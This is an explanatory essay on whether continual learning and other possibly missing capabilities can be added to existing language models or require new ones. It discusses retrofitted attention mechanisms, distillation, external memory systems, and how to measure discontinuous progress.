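# Adding a missing capability to existing AI models or training new ones from scratch

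## What a released AI model can and cannot learn

Many AI researchers think that today's models lack some ingredient of general intelligence, the ability to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. They most often name continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after release without losing what was known before. If they are right and someone finds the missing ingredient, developers might be able to add it to existing models, or they might have to train new ones from scratch. The improvement might come all at once or over many years. Understanding why each of these outcomes is possible requires knowing how a model gets its knowledge and what happens to that knowledge once people start using the model.

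### Weights and training

Most of the models in question are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a huge web of simple units in which every connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. These numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random. During training, a computer feeds the network an input, compares the output with a better one, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The abilities the network ends up with are stored in its weights, and "learning", in the field's strict sense, means changing them.

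Training has two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the facts a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further to turn the text predictor into a useful product, for instance with human ratings of the model's answers or with mathematics and coding problems whose solutions a computer can check. Anthropic uses the broader term "fine-tuning" for any further training of a pretrained model on additional data.

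According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by a team of more than 30 people, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The survey includes both refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. A good part of recent progress has therefore come from work on existing networks. This is some reason to think a missing capability could be added the same way, but not a strong one, because these methods have not yet supplied it.

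### Why a session leaves nothing behind

When post-training ends, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. From then on, its answers depend on the weights, which are the same for everyone, and on the context window, which belongs to a single session. The context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a "working memory", is all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response. It contains the provider's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own replies, including the one in progress. Anthropic's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, in the context window, although accuracy and recall get worse as it fills.

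When a user sends a message, the provider's software passes the whole conversation so far through the network. The network produces one token, the software appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. None of this changes the weights, so the model has access to earlier turns only because the software sends them again with each new message. Once the session closes, that text is gone from the context window, and the next session starts from the same weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article from Transformer, points out that praising a good answer doesn't change the weights either. A provider may use old conversations to train a later model, but this doesn't change the model that took part in them.

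A model can still adapt to the text in its context window, even though its weights stay the same. It can pick up a pattern from examples there, an ability called in-context learning that OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. When the window is nearly full, the provider's software can ask the model to summarize the conversation and replace it with the summary. The software can also save notes from one session and insert them at the start of the next.

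One obstacle to training a model continuously after release is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so an update that teaches something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers first saw this in very small networks more than 35 years ago, and an article in Transformer reports that it still affects large language models. Another obstacle is control, because malicious users could teach the model to behave badly if every user's feedback altered it. Developers also run their safety tests before release. According to the same article, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that those tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

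### The claim that something is missing

The best-known statement of the claim is *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models and found the models mediocre at jobs that should suit them, such as tidying up interview transcripts. Patel thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for building up context, examining their failures and improving with practice. A language model has the abilities it came with, and a user can do little except reword the instructions, which Patel compares to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Patel did see a model improve after a few corrected paragraphs while they were co-writing an essay, but what it had learned was "lost by the end of the session".

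Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They scored AI systems against a list of human cognitive abilities that psychologists had derived from a century of intelligence tests, and the systems scored effectively zero on long-term memory storage. The essay *Continual Learning*, which discusses their result, distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it, a difference that matters when choosing a remedy. A household robot can store a list of the plants it watered last week, but making the list longer would not have the same effect as learning, which would make the robot better at looking after plants, including kinds it has never encountered.

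Progress since then has been uneven. By autumn 2026, an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites this as a reason for now expecting superintelligence by 2030. Yet less than two weeks later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarked that GPT-6 can solve such problems "but it can't be my video editor". The two views are compatible because Patel still thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job, but expects AI systems that are very good at AI research to produce more general successors.

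Experts disagree about how much, if anything, is missing. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues on Interconnects that developers can get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale their present systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it looks. By contrast, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Amodei's company sells language models and Sutton co-founded one to build an alternative, so both have a financial stake in the question.

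Continual learning is the running example from here on, but researchers have also proposed other missing capabilities, including better sample efficiency (learning more from each example or trial), world models (internal simulations of an action's effects) and program search (looking for a short program that explains a few examples).

### Route and pace

The claim raises two questions. Can developers add the ingredient to existing models, or must they train a new kind of system from random weights? And does capability jump or change gradually when the ingredient arrives?

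Whether a missing capability can be added to an existing model or needs a new one trained from scratch is a separate question from how long it would take. Either route could be fast or slow, although an addition sounds like something a provider could switch on overnight and a new system sounds like a project of many years.

Adding a missing capability to an existing model could have a gradual or a sudden effect. A provider might attach a store of notes to its model, find that the notes help a little, and make better use of them with every release. Patel predicted similarly gradual progress in a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He expected labs to release a partial form of continual learning soon, but thought the human-level form might take another five to ten years, much as in-context learning has kept improving since GPT-3. The effect would be sudden if a developer instead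 discovered a short extra stage of training that enabled an existing model to learn on the job. Within weeks, customers might have a model that can take over whole jobs.

New systems could also bring either gradual progress or a sudden jump. Sutton and Khurram Javed, the two founders of Oak Lab, want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from human data. If the first such agents were weaker than language models and overtook them in small steps over a decade, a new kind of AI would have arrived without a jump. A jump could come from a design like HOPE, an experimental Google model in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. HOPE has at most 1.3 billion weights, against an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A lab might train a similar design at full size and find it years ahead of everything else.

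### How to measure a jump

"Years ahead" can be defined fairly exactly. The AI Impacts review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a jump, or "discontinuity", as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the earlier trend would predict. The size of the jump is the number of years of past progress it equals.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by calculating how many years the gain would have taken at the old rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a technology that stands still for a century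 and then catches up with its old trend line has made no jump. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large".

Computer chess shows how the measure works on real data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against one another, and its ratings rose steadily for decades. The AI Impacts review found one jump in the series, in 2007, worth a little over five years. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a separate case study by the same group, put the jump at four years and dated it to 2008. Part of the jump came from hardware, because the association had started to use a much faster computer just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a large rise at about that time, so better software must account for part of it. The gap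 between the two estimates is a warning that the size of a jump depends on the line drawn through the earlier points, which is a matter of judgement.

Large jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 historical trends and found jumps equal to ten or more years of progress in 20 of them, but only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that clearly broke with an established trend. These counts are high for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The thresholds are also rather demanding for AI. Only about six years separate GPT-3 from GPT-6, so an advance worth two or three years at that rate would fall far below the ten-year threshold and still astonish users.

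A jump is different from a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Patel expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in a single year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6. That would be a very fast takeoff, but if it consisted of many small improvements, each coming a little sooner than the last, none of them would count as a jump.

### The best model, the fleet and the economy

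The size of a jump also depends on whether one measures the best model in any lab or the best model available to the public. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it only in June, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. For those four months, the best model was more capable than any that customers could use.

The fleet is all the running copies of a model, or of a provider's models, at a given time. It makes a jump when most of those copies become much more capable within a short period. AI Impacts argues that such jumps are not routine just because software is easy to copy. A new audio player can run on a great many machines, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse, so people take it up gradually. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened in the software, but it is hard to see how it could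 create one. With continual learning, copies could start to differ. Updating the weights that serve one customer is a separate task from merging what all the copies have learned into a shared model, and Patel thinks that merging may be harder. One company's copy might therefore improve enormously while the rest of the fleet stayed the same.

Economic effect, in output, profits or jobs, is a different measure. AI Impacts notes that nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in destruction per dollar, because the first ones cost so much. Modest technical steps may also add up to a sudden change in what AI is worth to an employer. Patel's 2025 essay comes close to predicting this. It forecast a "broken early version" of continual learning and plenty of warning before a fully working one, but still "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once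 the problem was solved.

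## Where adding to a model ends and training a new one begins

Many systems fall between adding an ingredient to an existing model and training a new one. In 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3.2, which started from its predecessor's weights, received a new mechanism for reading long texts, and then went through almost a trillion tokens of further training. It could be called an upgraded old model or a cheap new one, so it is more useful to ask how much of the old model remains and how much the change costs.

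### From prompts to random weights

The table orders the possible changes by how much of the old model they preserve. The compute shares are rough.

| Step | What developers keep | What they change | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | All weights | The text and tools available in a session | None |
| External memory | All weights | Notes, documents or a database outside the weights | None or almost none |
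| Small adapters | All original weights, frozen | A small set of extra weights | Usually well under 1% |
| Further post-training | The architecture and the starting weights | Many or all weights, slightly | From far below 1% to more than 10% |
| Retrofit | Most weights, at least as a starting point | Part of the architecture, then often all weights slightly | From below 0.1% to several percent |
| New model that reuses an old one's data or outputs | Training text, answers or probabilities | All weights, often the architecture too | Anything up to the full cost |
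| From-scratch system | General know-how and hardware | Everything else | 100% or more |

A provider can change prompts, tools and external memory at any time because doing so leaves the weights unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides methods differently from the table. A system can improve during use by changing something that persists, such as its prompts, adapters, external memory or weights. It can also use more computation on the current answer, for instance by making many attempts and picking the best. Extra computation normally changes nothing that persists after the answer is complete, so it cannot provide continual learning by itself.

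The best-known small adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A network stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes one of these matrices, $W$, and adds the product of two thin ones, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, developers train about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Every training example still passes through the whole network, so most of the saving in compute comes from using few examples. After training, developers can add $BA$ into $W$ and run the model as before, or they can keep a separate adapter for each customer. However, two thin matrices can express only a limited range of changes to $W$.

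Further post-training leaves the architecture unchanged, but it can cost far more than replacing one part of the network. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, while Zhipu AI changed the attention mechanism of its GLM-5 model using less than 0.1% as many tokens as it had used to train the base model.

A model that starts from random weights may still inherit a lot from an older model, because its developers can train it on text the older model wrote. The last row of the table covers designs that use neither weights nor outputs from today's models, such as the agents Sutton and Javed want to build at Oak Lab.

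### Four tests

Four questions help to place an ingredient on this scale:

1. Do developers reuse the old weights?
2. How much compute does the change need, compared with training the new design from the start?
3. Must the provider change the software that runs the model?
4. Does the added version work as well as one trained with the ingredient from the start?

If a lab can reuse its weights and needs little compute, it could have the ingredient within weeks of learning how to build it. The need for new software may delay its release to customers. Comparing the modified model with one trained with the ingredient from the start shows whether adding it later is a full substitute or a stopgap. Good evidence on this is rare because it requires training the same model twice.

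### Sparse attention in a finished model

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine attention, which lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens, with a feed-forward component that then processes each token separately. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation it requires.

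DeepSeek's sparse attention reduces the work by selecting. A small component, the lightning indexer, gives each earlier token a relevance score, and the main attention mechanism reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is less than 2% of them. The score of an earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$ is

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

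Here $k_s$ is a list of numbers that describes the earlier token, and each $q_{t,j}$ describes something that might be relevant to the current token. The dot product measures how well the two lists match, ReLU turns negative matches into zero, and the weights $w_{t,j}$ set how much each match counts. The indexer still compares every pair of tokens, but each comparison takes far less computation than in full attention.

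DeepSeek added this mechanism to V3.1-Terminus, a finished model, in two stages. It first froze all the existing weights and trained only the indexer to reproduce the pattern of the model's full attention, using 2.1 billion tokens. It then turned on the selection and trained all the weights on another 943.7 billion tokens. Together, the two stages used about 3% as many tokens as the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained its next large model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Token counts somewhat understate the computation used in the two stages, because the texts were very long, and long texts need more computation per token.

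The retrofitted model performed about as well as the original. On ChatbotArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, an experimental version of V3.2 and its predecessor had closely matched ratings after the same post-training. On an independent test of long documents, the new model scored four points higher. However, providers needed new software to run it and could not just load the new weights into their old systems. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) divides the mechanism into two GPU programs, one that scores and selects tokens and another that performs attention on them.

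DeepSeek may have used far more training than the change required. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes adding the same mechanism to a model that had trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. This took about 23 billion more tokens, roughly a fortieth of what DeepSeek used. On four long-text tests, the new version scored higher than the old one on two, the same on one and about three points lower on the other. After the same fine-tuning, the two versions tied.

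They also tried the mechanism with the old weights frozen, training only the indexer on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash. On RULER, a benchmark for finding and combining information in long texts, the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.2 to 71.4, while scores on short texts barely moved. They then trained all the weights together with the indexer on 150 billion tokens. The gap at 128,000 tokens shrank to 0.35 points, and the model beat the original at several shorter lengths. The mechanism therefore worked fairly well when added to frozen weights, but better when the whole model was trained with it. Adding parts to frozen weights is also practical at large scale. *SparDA* (2026) describes training a small extra component on a frozen model of 754 billion weights to predict which tokens the next layer will select.

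DeepSeek has since built sparse attention into new models. V4 compresses the record of earlier tokens before selecting from it. With a million tokens of context, its larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for earlier tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the next model used sparse attention from the start of its training on 45 trillion tokens. Its base version roughly matches V4-Pro's with a third of the weights. These results don't isolate the benefit of training with sparse attention from early on, because DeepSeek also changed the data and much of the rest of the design. They do suggest a sensible order of work, in which a lab tries an idea on an existing model and redesigns around it the next time it pretrains.

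### Replacing most of the attention layers

A more drastic retrofit replaces most of the attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called the state, and update it as each token arrives. In these layers, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. They are called linear attention or linear recurrent networks, and Mamba is a well-known design. A model that mixes them with ordinary attention layers is a hybrid.

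The old weights turn out to fit the new layers. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query for what the token needs, a key for what it can be matched on, and a value for the information it passes along. The layer compares the current query with all earlier keys, converts the results into percentages with a function called softmax, and averages the values accordingly. Without softmax, the calculation can take a different form:

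$$\sum_s (q_t \cdot k_s)\,v_s = \Big(\sum_s v_s k_s^\top\Big)\,q_t$$

The part in large brackets doesn't depend on the current query, so the network can keep it as a running total and discard the individual tokens. It can still use the original weights to compute queries, keys and values. But simply dropping softmax from attention gives poor results. Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, therefore gave the new layers a larger state and a few extra weights, then trained them to imitate the original model.

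Their method needed only 20 billion tokens, and each conversion took less than five days on eight A100 GPUs. Comparable Mamba-style models trained from scratch had used between 1.2 trillion and more than 5 trillion tokens. The original model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, scored 8.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades. The converted model scored 7.3 with half its attention layers left, 6.7 with a quarter and 5.6 with none. Mathematics scores fell more than general knowledge scores. Going from half to a quarter of the attention layers cut the score on school-level word problems from 59 to 38, but the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 57 to 54. This fits the researchers' assumption that most of the knowledge is in the feed-forward layers, which they had copied unchanged and at first kept frozen.

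A converted model can depend heavily on the weights it inherits. Wang and colleagues converted half of another model's attention layers twice, once copying the old attention weights into the new layers and once starting those layers from random weights. The training and the rest of the network were the same both times. The model scored 48 on MMLU with the copied weights and 26 with the random ones, while guessing would give 25. With this amount of training, losing the weights of half its attention layers was enough to reduce a competent model to near-guessing on MMLU.

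Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, extended the idea at Nvidia. They started from a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights and searched for the attention layers that mattered most. Of the 28 layers, they kept full attention in two, limited attention to recent text in another two, and replaced the rest with a linear design of their own. They trained the converted model on 400 billion tokens, keeping the feed-forward weights frozen for the first 50 billion. With 64,000 tokens of context, it generated text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, a model of similar size. To rule out better data as the cause of its test results, the team trained the original Qwen2.5 further on the same text. The converted model scored two to three points higher on four groups of tests.

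Training the final model took about 8,200 GPU hours, or eleven days on the team's 32 GPUs, while the search for its design took about 10,200. Similarly, finding out what to add to an existing model could easily take more computing time than adding it.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a design found this way may not be the best one to train from scratch. They still recommend conversion as a filter that takes little compute, arguing that a design that fails in a converted model is unlikely to succeed in full pretraining. This argument is reasonable for variants of attention but weaker for a missing capability, since a design might fail the filter because it needs a very different kind of weights.

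Conversion now takes less training than it did then. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) finds that much of the training in a naive conversion goes to repairing poor initial settings. The old weights supply queries, keys and values, but not the settings for how quickly the new layer's state should fade or how strongly each token should alter it. Estimating these settings from the old model's attention patterns lets the new model reach the same quality with a ninth to a fifth of the tokens. *LT2* (2026) converts a less common design, extending an existing recipe for hybrids to a transformer that passes its input through the same layers several times. Its training stages use 100 million, 600 million and 600 million tokens.

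The GLM-5 team had less success with linear attention. They converted half of the layers in a 9-billion-weight model and trained it on 190 billion tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the two linear versions lost 8 to 11 points on RULER and 7 to 10 on a test of searching through code, although one of them improved at learning from examples in its context. The researchers attribute the losses to information that efficient mechanisms lose when developers add them to a trained model. Sparse attention avoids this problem because it stores every token and selects which ones to use. But linear attention compresses tokens into a fixed-size summary, which has to discard something even if the model is trained that way from the start. Without a version of the same model trained with linear attention from the start, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the summary and how much from adding it late.

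### Distillation, or inheriting ability without weights

These conversions rely heavily on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Suppose a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra." In ordinary pretraining, the network learns only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 90% for "Canberra" and 6% for "Sydney", so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. In a simpler method, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as text.

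Neither method requires the two networks to share an architecture or any weights. Wang and colleagues, for instance, later used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to teach converted models with 3 billion and 8 billion. The smaller models got their starting weights from models of their own size and gained further ability from the larger one.

A student model trained only on its teacher's writing may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and using the teacher's probabilities to correct it. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) applies this method to two models in which linear layers replace three quarters of the full attention. During such training, the student's text can collapse into repetition or unrelated prose. For V4, DeepSeek instead uses the technique to train a single model to learn from several specialists,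 each trained separately in a subject such as mathematics or coding.

Imitation can be very accurate. When DeepSeek trained V3.2 on text from its specialist models, the result was only slightly worse than the specialists in their own fields, and reinforcement learning removed the difference. But these models all started from the same pretrained weights. The experiment with random attention weights suggests that a short period of distillation can't replace that shared start, so a completely new architecture would probably need much longer training.

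A more important limit here is that distillation can't transfer an ability that no existing model has. A new kind of system might get its language and factual knowledge from today's models, while its own design lets it keep learning. That would spare its developers some of the work of starting over, provided the system can learn from a teacher model's text.

### Preserving an ability and adding one

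The attention retrofits show that developers can often change a trained model's architecture cheaply. They are weaker evidence that developers can add a missing capability, because most of them aim to preserve what the model could already do. DeepSeek's indexer first learned to reproduce the old attention pattern, and Wang and colleagues trained their new layers to reproduce the old model's answers. If this training had worked perfectly, the new model would have behaved like the old one and cost less to run. Lower costs may still help developers add capabilities indirectly. *DeepSeek-V4* describes efficient handling of very long contexts as a foundation for exploring "future paradigms like online learning", in which a model would learn during use.

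Vision is a real ability that developers have added to existing text models. A text model can't take in pictures, so developers connect it to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into lists of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form that the text model uses for tokens, and the model processes them alongside the words. Developers commonly train the projector on captioned pictures while keeping the text model frozen, then fine-tune some or all of the system. The old weights remain in use, the extra training is small compared with pretraining, and the provider has to add software for handling images.

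Even so, DeepSeek included images from the start of V4.1-Flash's pretraining. The model's design suggests why this might help. It contains many small subnetworks, known as experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Image and text tokens may favour different experts, so DeepSeek balances the load separately for the two. In a text model that receives its vision encoder later, all the experts have developed on text alone. The possible benefit of early training is inferred from this design rather than from a measurement.

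Vision was also convenient to add, because the text model could already reason about objects and scenes described in words and lacked only a way to take in images. Continual learning may be harder to add, because it requires a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

Memory is closer to a missing capability. *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) starts with a frozen Llama model of about a billion weights and restricts four of its layers to short stretches of text. To make up for the loss, it adds a memory made of small networks that update themselves as the model reads. These networks have 17 million weights and were trained on a billion tokens, plus some fine-tuning. On LongHealth, a test about long medical records, the restricted model scored 14.5% without the memory and 40.8% with it, compared with 54.3% for the original. The model with added memory beat the original on some retrieval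 tests, but the memory mostly recovered an ability the original already had, with less computation.

In *Mixture of Chapters*, Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a memory, a bank of learned entries it can draw on, from the start. It predicted text better than an ordinary transformer trained with the same compute, and it forgot less in later training. After fine-tuning, the ordinary model's score on a science exam fell by 6.7 points, while the score of the model with the memory fell by 2.7. Both models were very small, and some of their scores were close to guessing. Because the ordinary model had no memory bank at all, the comparison shows that a built-in memory can help, but not that it has to be there from the start.

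DeepSeek likewise built Engram, a memory module with 196 billion weights, into V4.1-Flash. A lab that already plans to pretrain a new model has little reason to find out whether it could have added such a module to the old one, which is another reason evidence on the last of the four tests is so thin.

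## Memory kept outside the weights

Developers can give a model a memory without training it by having software carry text from one session to the next. Chat assistants and coding agents already work this way. Jaber and Jaber (2026) point out in *Memoir* that long contexts and retrieval expand what a model can read but don't make recent experience part of its weights. The dispute is over whether a model that can read a record of its experience also needs that experience in its weights.

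### How a fact reaches a later session

Suppose a bakery owner plans her orders with an AI assistant. In March she mentions that her flour supplier doesn't deliver on Wednesdays. In May she starts a new session and asks for a plan for a busy week. The model's weights contain nothing about her supplier, so the model has to be given that fact as text.

One way to get it there is retrieval. The software cuts old conversations into passages, and a small network called an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the May request comes in, the software converts it in the same way and scores every stored passage against it:

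$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the list for the request and $d$ is the list for a passage. A score near 1 means the request and passage are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they are mostly unrelated. The software copies the few highest-scoring passages into the context window, and the model reads them along with the request. An agent can also run searches itself and reword the query if the results look useless.

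A saved profile is simpler. After the March session, the model writes a short statement, such as "The flour supplier doesn't deliver on Wednesdays", and the software puts the whole list of these statements at the start of every later session. The model therefore doesn't depend on a search to find the right statement, but the list has to stay short because the model must read all of it every time.

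Agents that work on a project often use instruction files, which are plain text files in the project's folder. The software loads them when the agent starts, and either a person or the agent can edit them. If there are many files, the software may load only their titles at first, and the agent can then open a file when it seems relevant.

In a very long session, any summary of the earlier conversation also has to include the fact. The model loses whatever the summary omits, unless the software has kept a transcript that the model can search.

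All of these leave the memory in a form that people can read, correct, delete and move to another system. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on continual learning notes that a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's coding agent and finish it with Anthropic's.

### Where it can be lost

Saving and using the bakery's fact can fail at five points. The model may not save the fact, because in March it was only a passing remark. It may save the wrong thing, such as "Order flour on Tuesdays" without the reason, which is good advice only until the supplier changes its schedule. If the supplier starts delivering on Wednesdays in April, the memory store may end up with two contradictory notes. In May, the search may rank the note too low because a request about "the week of the wedding fair" has little in common with a note about deliveries. Even with the right note in its context window, the model may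 draw up a plan that ignores it.

Small failure rates compound. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, independently, all five succeed $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is 59%.

Summaries are especially risky, because the model must decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) records an extreme case, in which an agent handled tasks in simulated everyday apps and rewrote its notes as it worked. After 60 steps, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model shrank the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. To prevent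 this, the researchers stored the notes as separate entries and let the model add or edit a few at a time.

### Training a model to keep notes

Developers can also train a model to keep better notes. In *Memory-R1* (2025), Yan and colleagues gave a model four possible actions for each new piece of information: add a note, update one, delete one, or do nothing. A second model then answered questions using the notes. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first model when the answers were right, so nobody had to label which notes were good.

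In one example, a user said that he had adopted a dog named Buddy, and later that he had adopted another named Scout. The untrained note-keeper treated the second statement as a contradiction, deleted Buddy and added Scout. The trained one updated the note to include both dogs.

This bolt-on has two parts. The provider trains the skill of keeping notes into the weights once, before release, while the facts about Buddy and Scout stay outside them. The provider can then improve the skill with each new version of its model without deciding which facts to store for any particular user.

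### Lambert's case for better context

Nathan Lambert thinks that this kind of memory, attached to improving models, will be enough. In 2025 he replied to Patel that continual learning, as Patel describes it, is a systems problem rather than a learning problem. Human employees do well partly because they have absorbed years of emails, meetings and past mistakes. Lambert knew of nobody who had put all of that into a form a language model could read, so the models' poor performance as employees didn't prove much about their ability to learn. By one estimate, everything he had published on his own site came to about 500,000 tokens, which would have fit into an existing model's context window, but he had never tried putting it there.

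Lambert extrapolates the rest of his argument from current trends. Models are getting better at using what is in their context, especially since developers began training them to reason at length before they answer. Context windows are growing, and providers are connecting their assistants to users' files and messages. Lambert expected better context management in 2026 and, perhaps in 2027, adaptation that feels rapid to users. He didn't claim that the result would learn as people do, and he thinks the comparison is a distraction, like an aircraft company worrying about whether its planes resemble birds.

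He also conceded that context might not be enough for the hardest work, such as new research in biology, where he thought models would need to learn new behaviour through training. His claim covers ordinary jobs that depend on knowing a particular workplace.

### The saxophone

Patel replies with a thought experiment. A student who has never touched a saxophone tries to play one, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes, tries to play and adds to them. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast version, the queue of students is infinitely long. Patel maintains that no notes would let the next student play well on the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into a brain. He thinks many workplace skills are like this, and that an AI system limited to passing text files between sessions won't be able to do whole jobs as well as people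 do.

The argument holds even with good notes and a large context window, because some skills can't be fully described or learned by reading alone. A saxophonist, for example, makes many fine adjustments of breath, lips and fingers that she couldn't describe, and someone who read a description would still need practice to play.

But a language model, unlike the reader in the analogy, is not a beginner. It has already read more about editing, law or programming than any person could. When it starts at a new company, it is more like a professional saxophonist joining a new band, who can learn a lot from a page of notes about the set list and the singer's habits. How far Patel's argument applies to a job therefore depends on how much of the job requires skills the model lacks, rather than local information.

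Notes can contain examples as well as advice. Software could save the corrected paragraphs that helped Patel's model and load them in the next session. This works until the corrections outgrow the context window. An editor who produces 20,000 tokens of corrections a day would have 2.5 million after six months, too many for even a million-token window. The software would then have to select or summarize, and the pattern that matters may be spread over hundreds of corrections, with no single one that shows it clearly enough for a search to find.

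### Tests of recall

The evidence on remembering facts favours Lambert. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test with 500 questions about long, made-up histories of conversations between a user and an assistant. Answering them can require finding a single detail, combining several sessions, working out when something happened, noticing that a fact has changed, or recognising that the answer isn't there. Each history in the shorter version has about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant sessions, but 61% when it had to read the whole history. So the model could use the information but often failed to pick it out.

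Better software closed much of that gap within about a year. *Hindsight* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that keeps separate stores for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries of people and things, and beliefs that can change. An open model with 20 billion weights scored 39% on LongMemEval when it read the full history and 83.6% when it used this system. The weights were the same in both runs, so the whole gain came from what the software gave the model to read. With a stronger model, the system reached 91.4%.

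All these questions, though, are like the one about the flour supplier in that the system only has to find and repeat an answer somebody stated. Patel's complaint is that models don't get better at the work.

### Tests of improvement with practice

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested whether notes make a model better at a series of similar tasks. Models solved problems one after another and updated a page of notes after each, without seeing the correct answers. One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it found that a short Python program could try all the combinations and saved the program in its notes. Smaller models improved much less, partly because they came up with fewer solutions worth saving.

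The jump from 10% to 99% with no change to the weights is weaker evidence against the saxophone argument than it looks, because everything one needs to know about the Game of 24 fits into a few lines of code. Gains are smaller when the work is messier. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) had an agent draw general lessons from its successes and failures at website tasks such as managing an online shop or finding a post in a forum. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, the lessons raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%.

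Who writes the notes also matters. *SkillsBench* (Li et al., 2026) tested agents on tasks from 11 fields, with and without short guides to the procedures involved. Guides written by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 4.5 points in software engineering, which developers train models on heavily, and 51.9 points in health care. Guides written by the agents gave no benefit on average. The agents wrote them before attempting the tasks, so this result doesn't show whether agents can write useful notes from experience, but it suggests that guides help by supplying information the model lacks.
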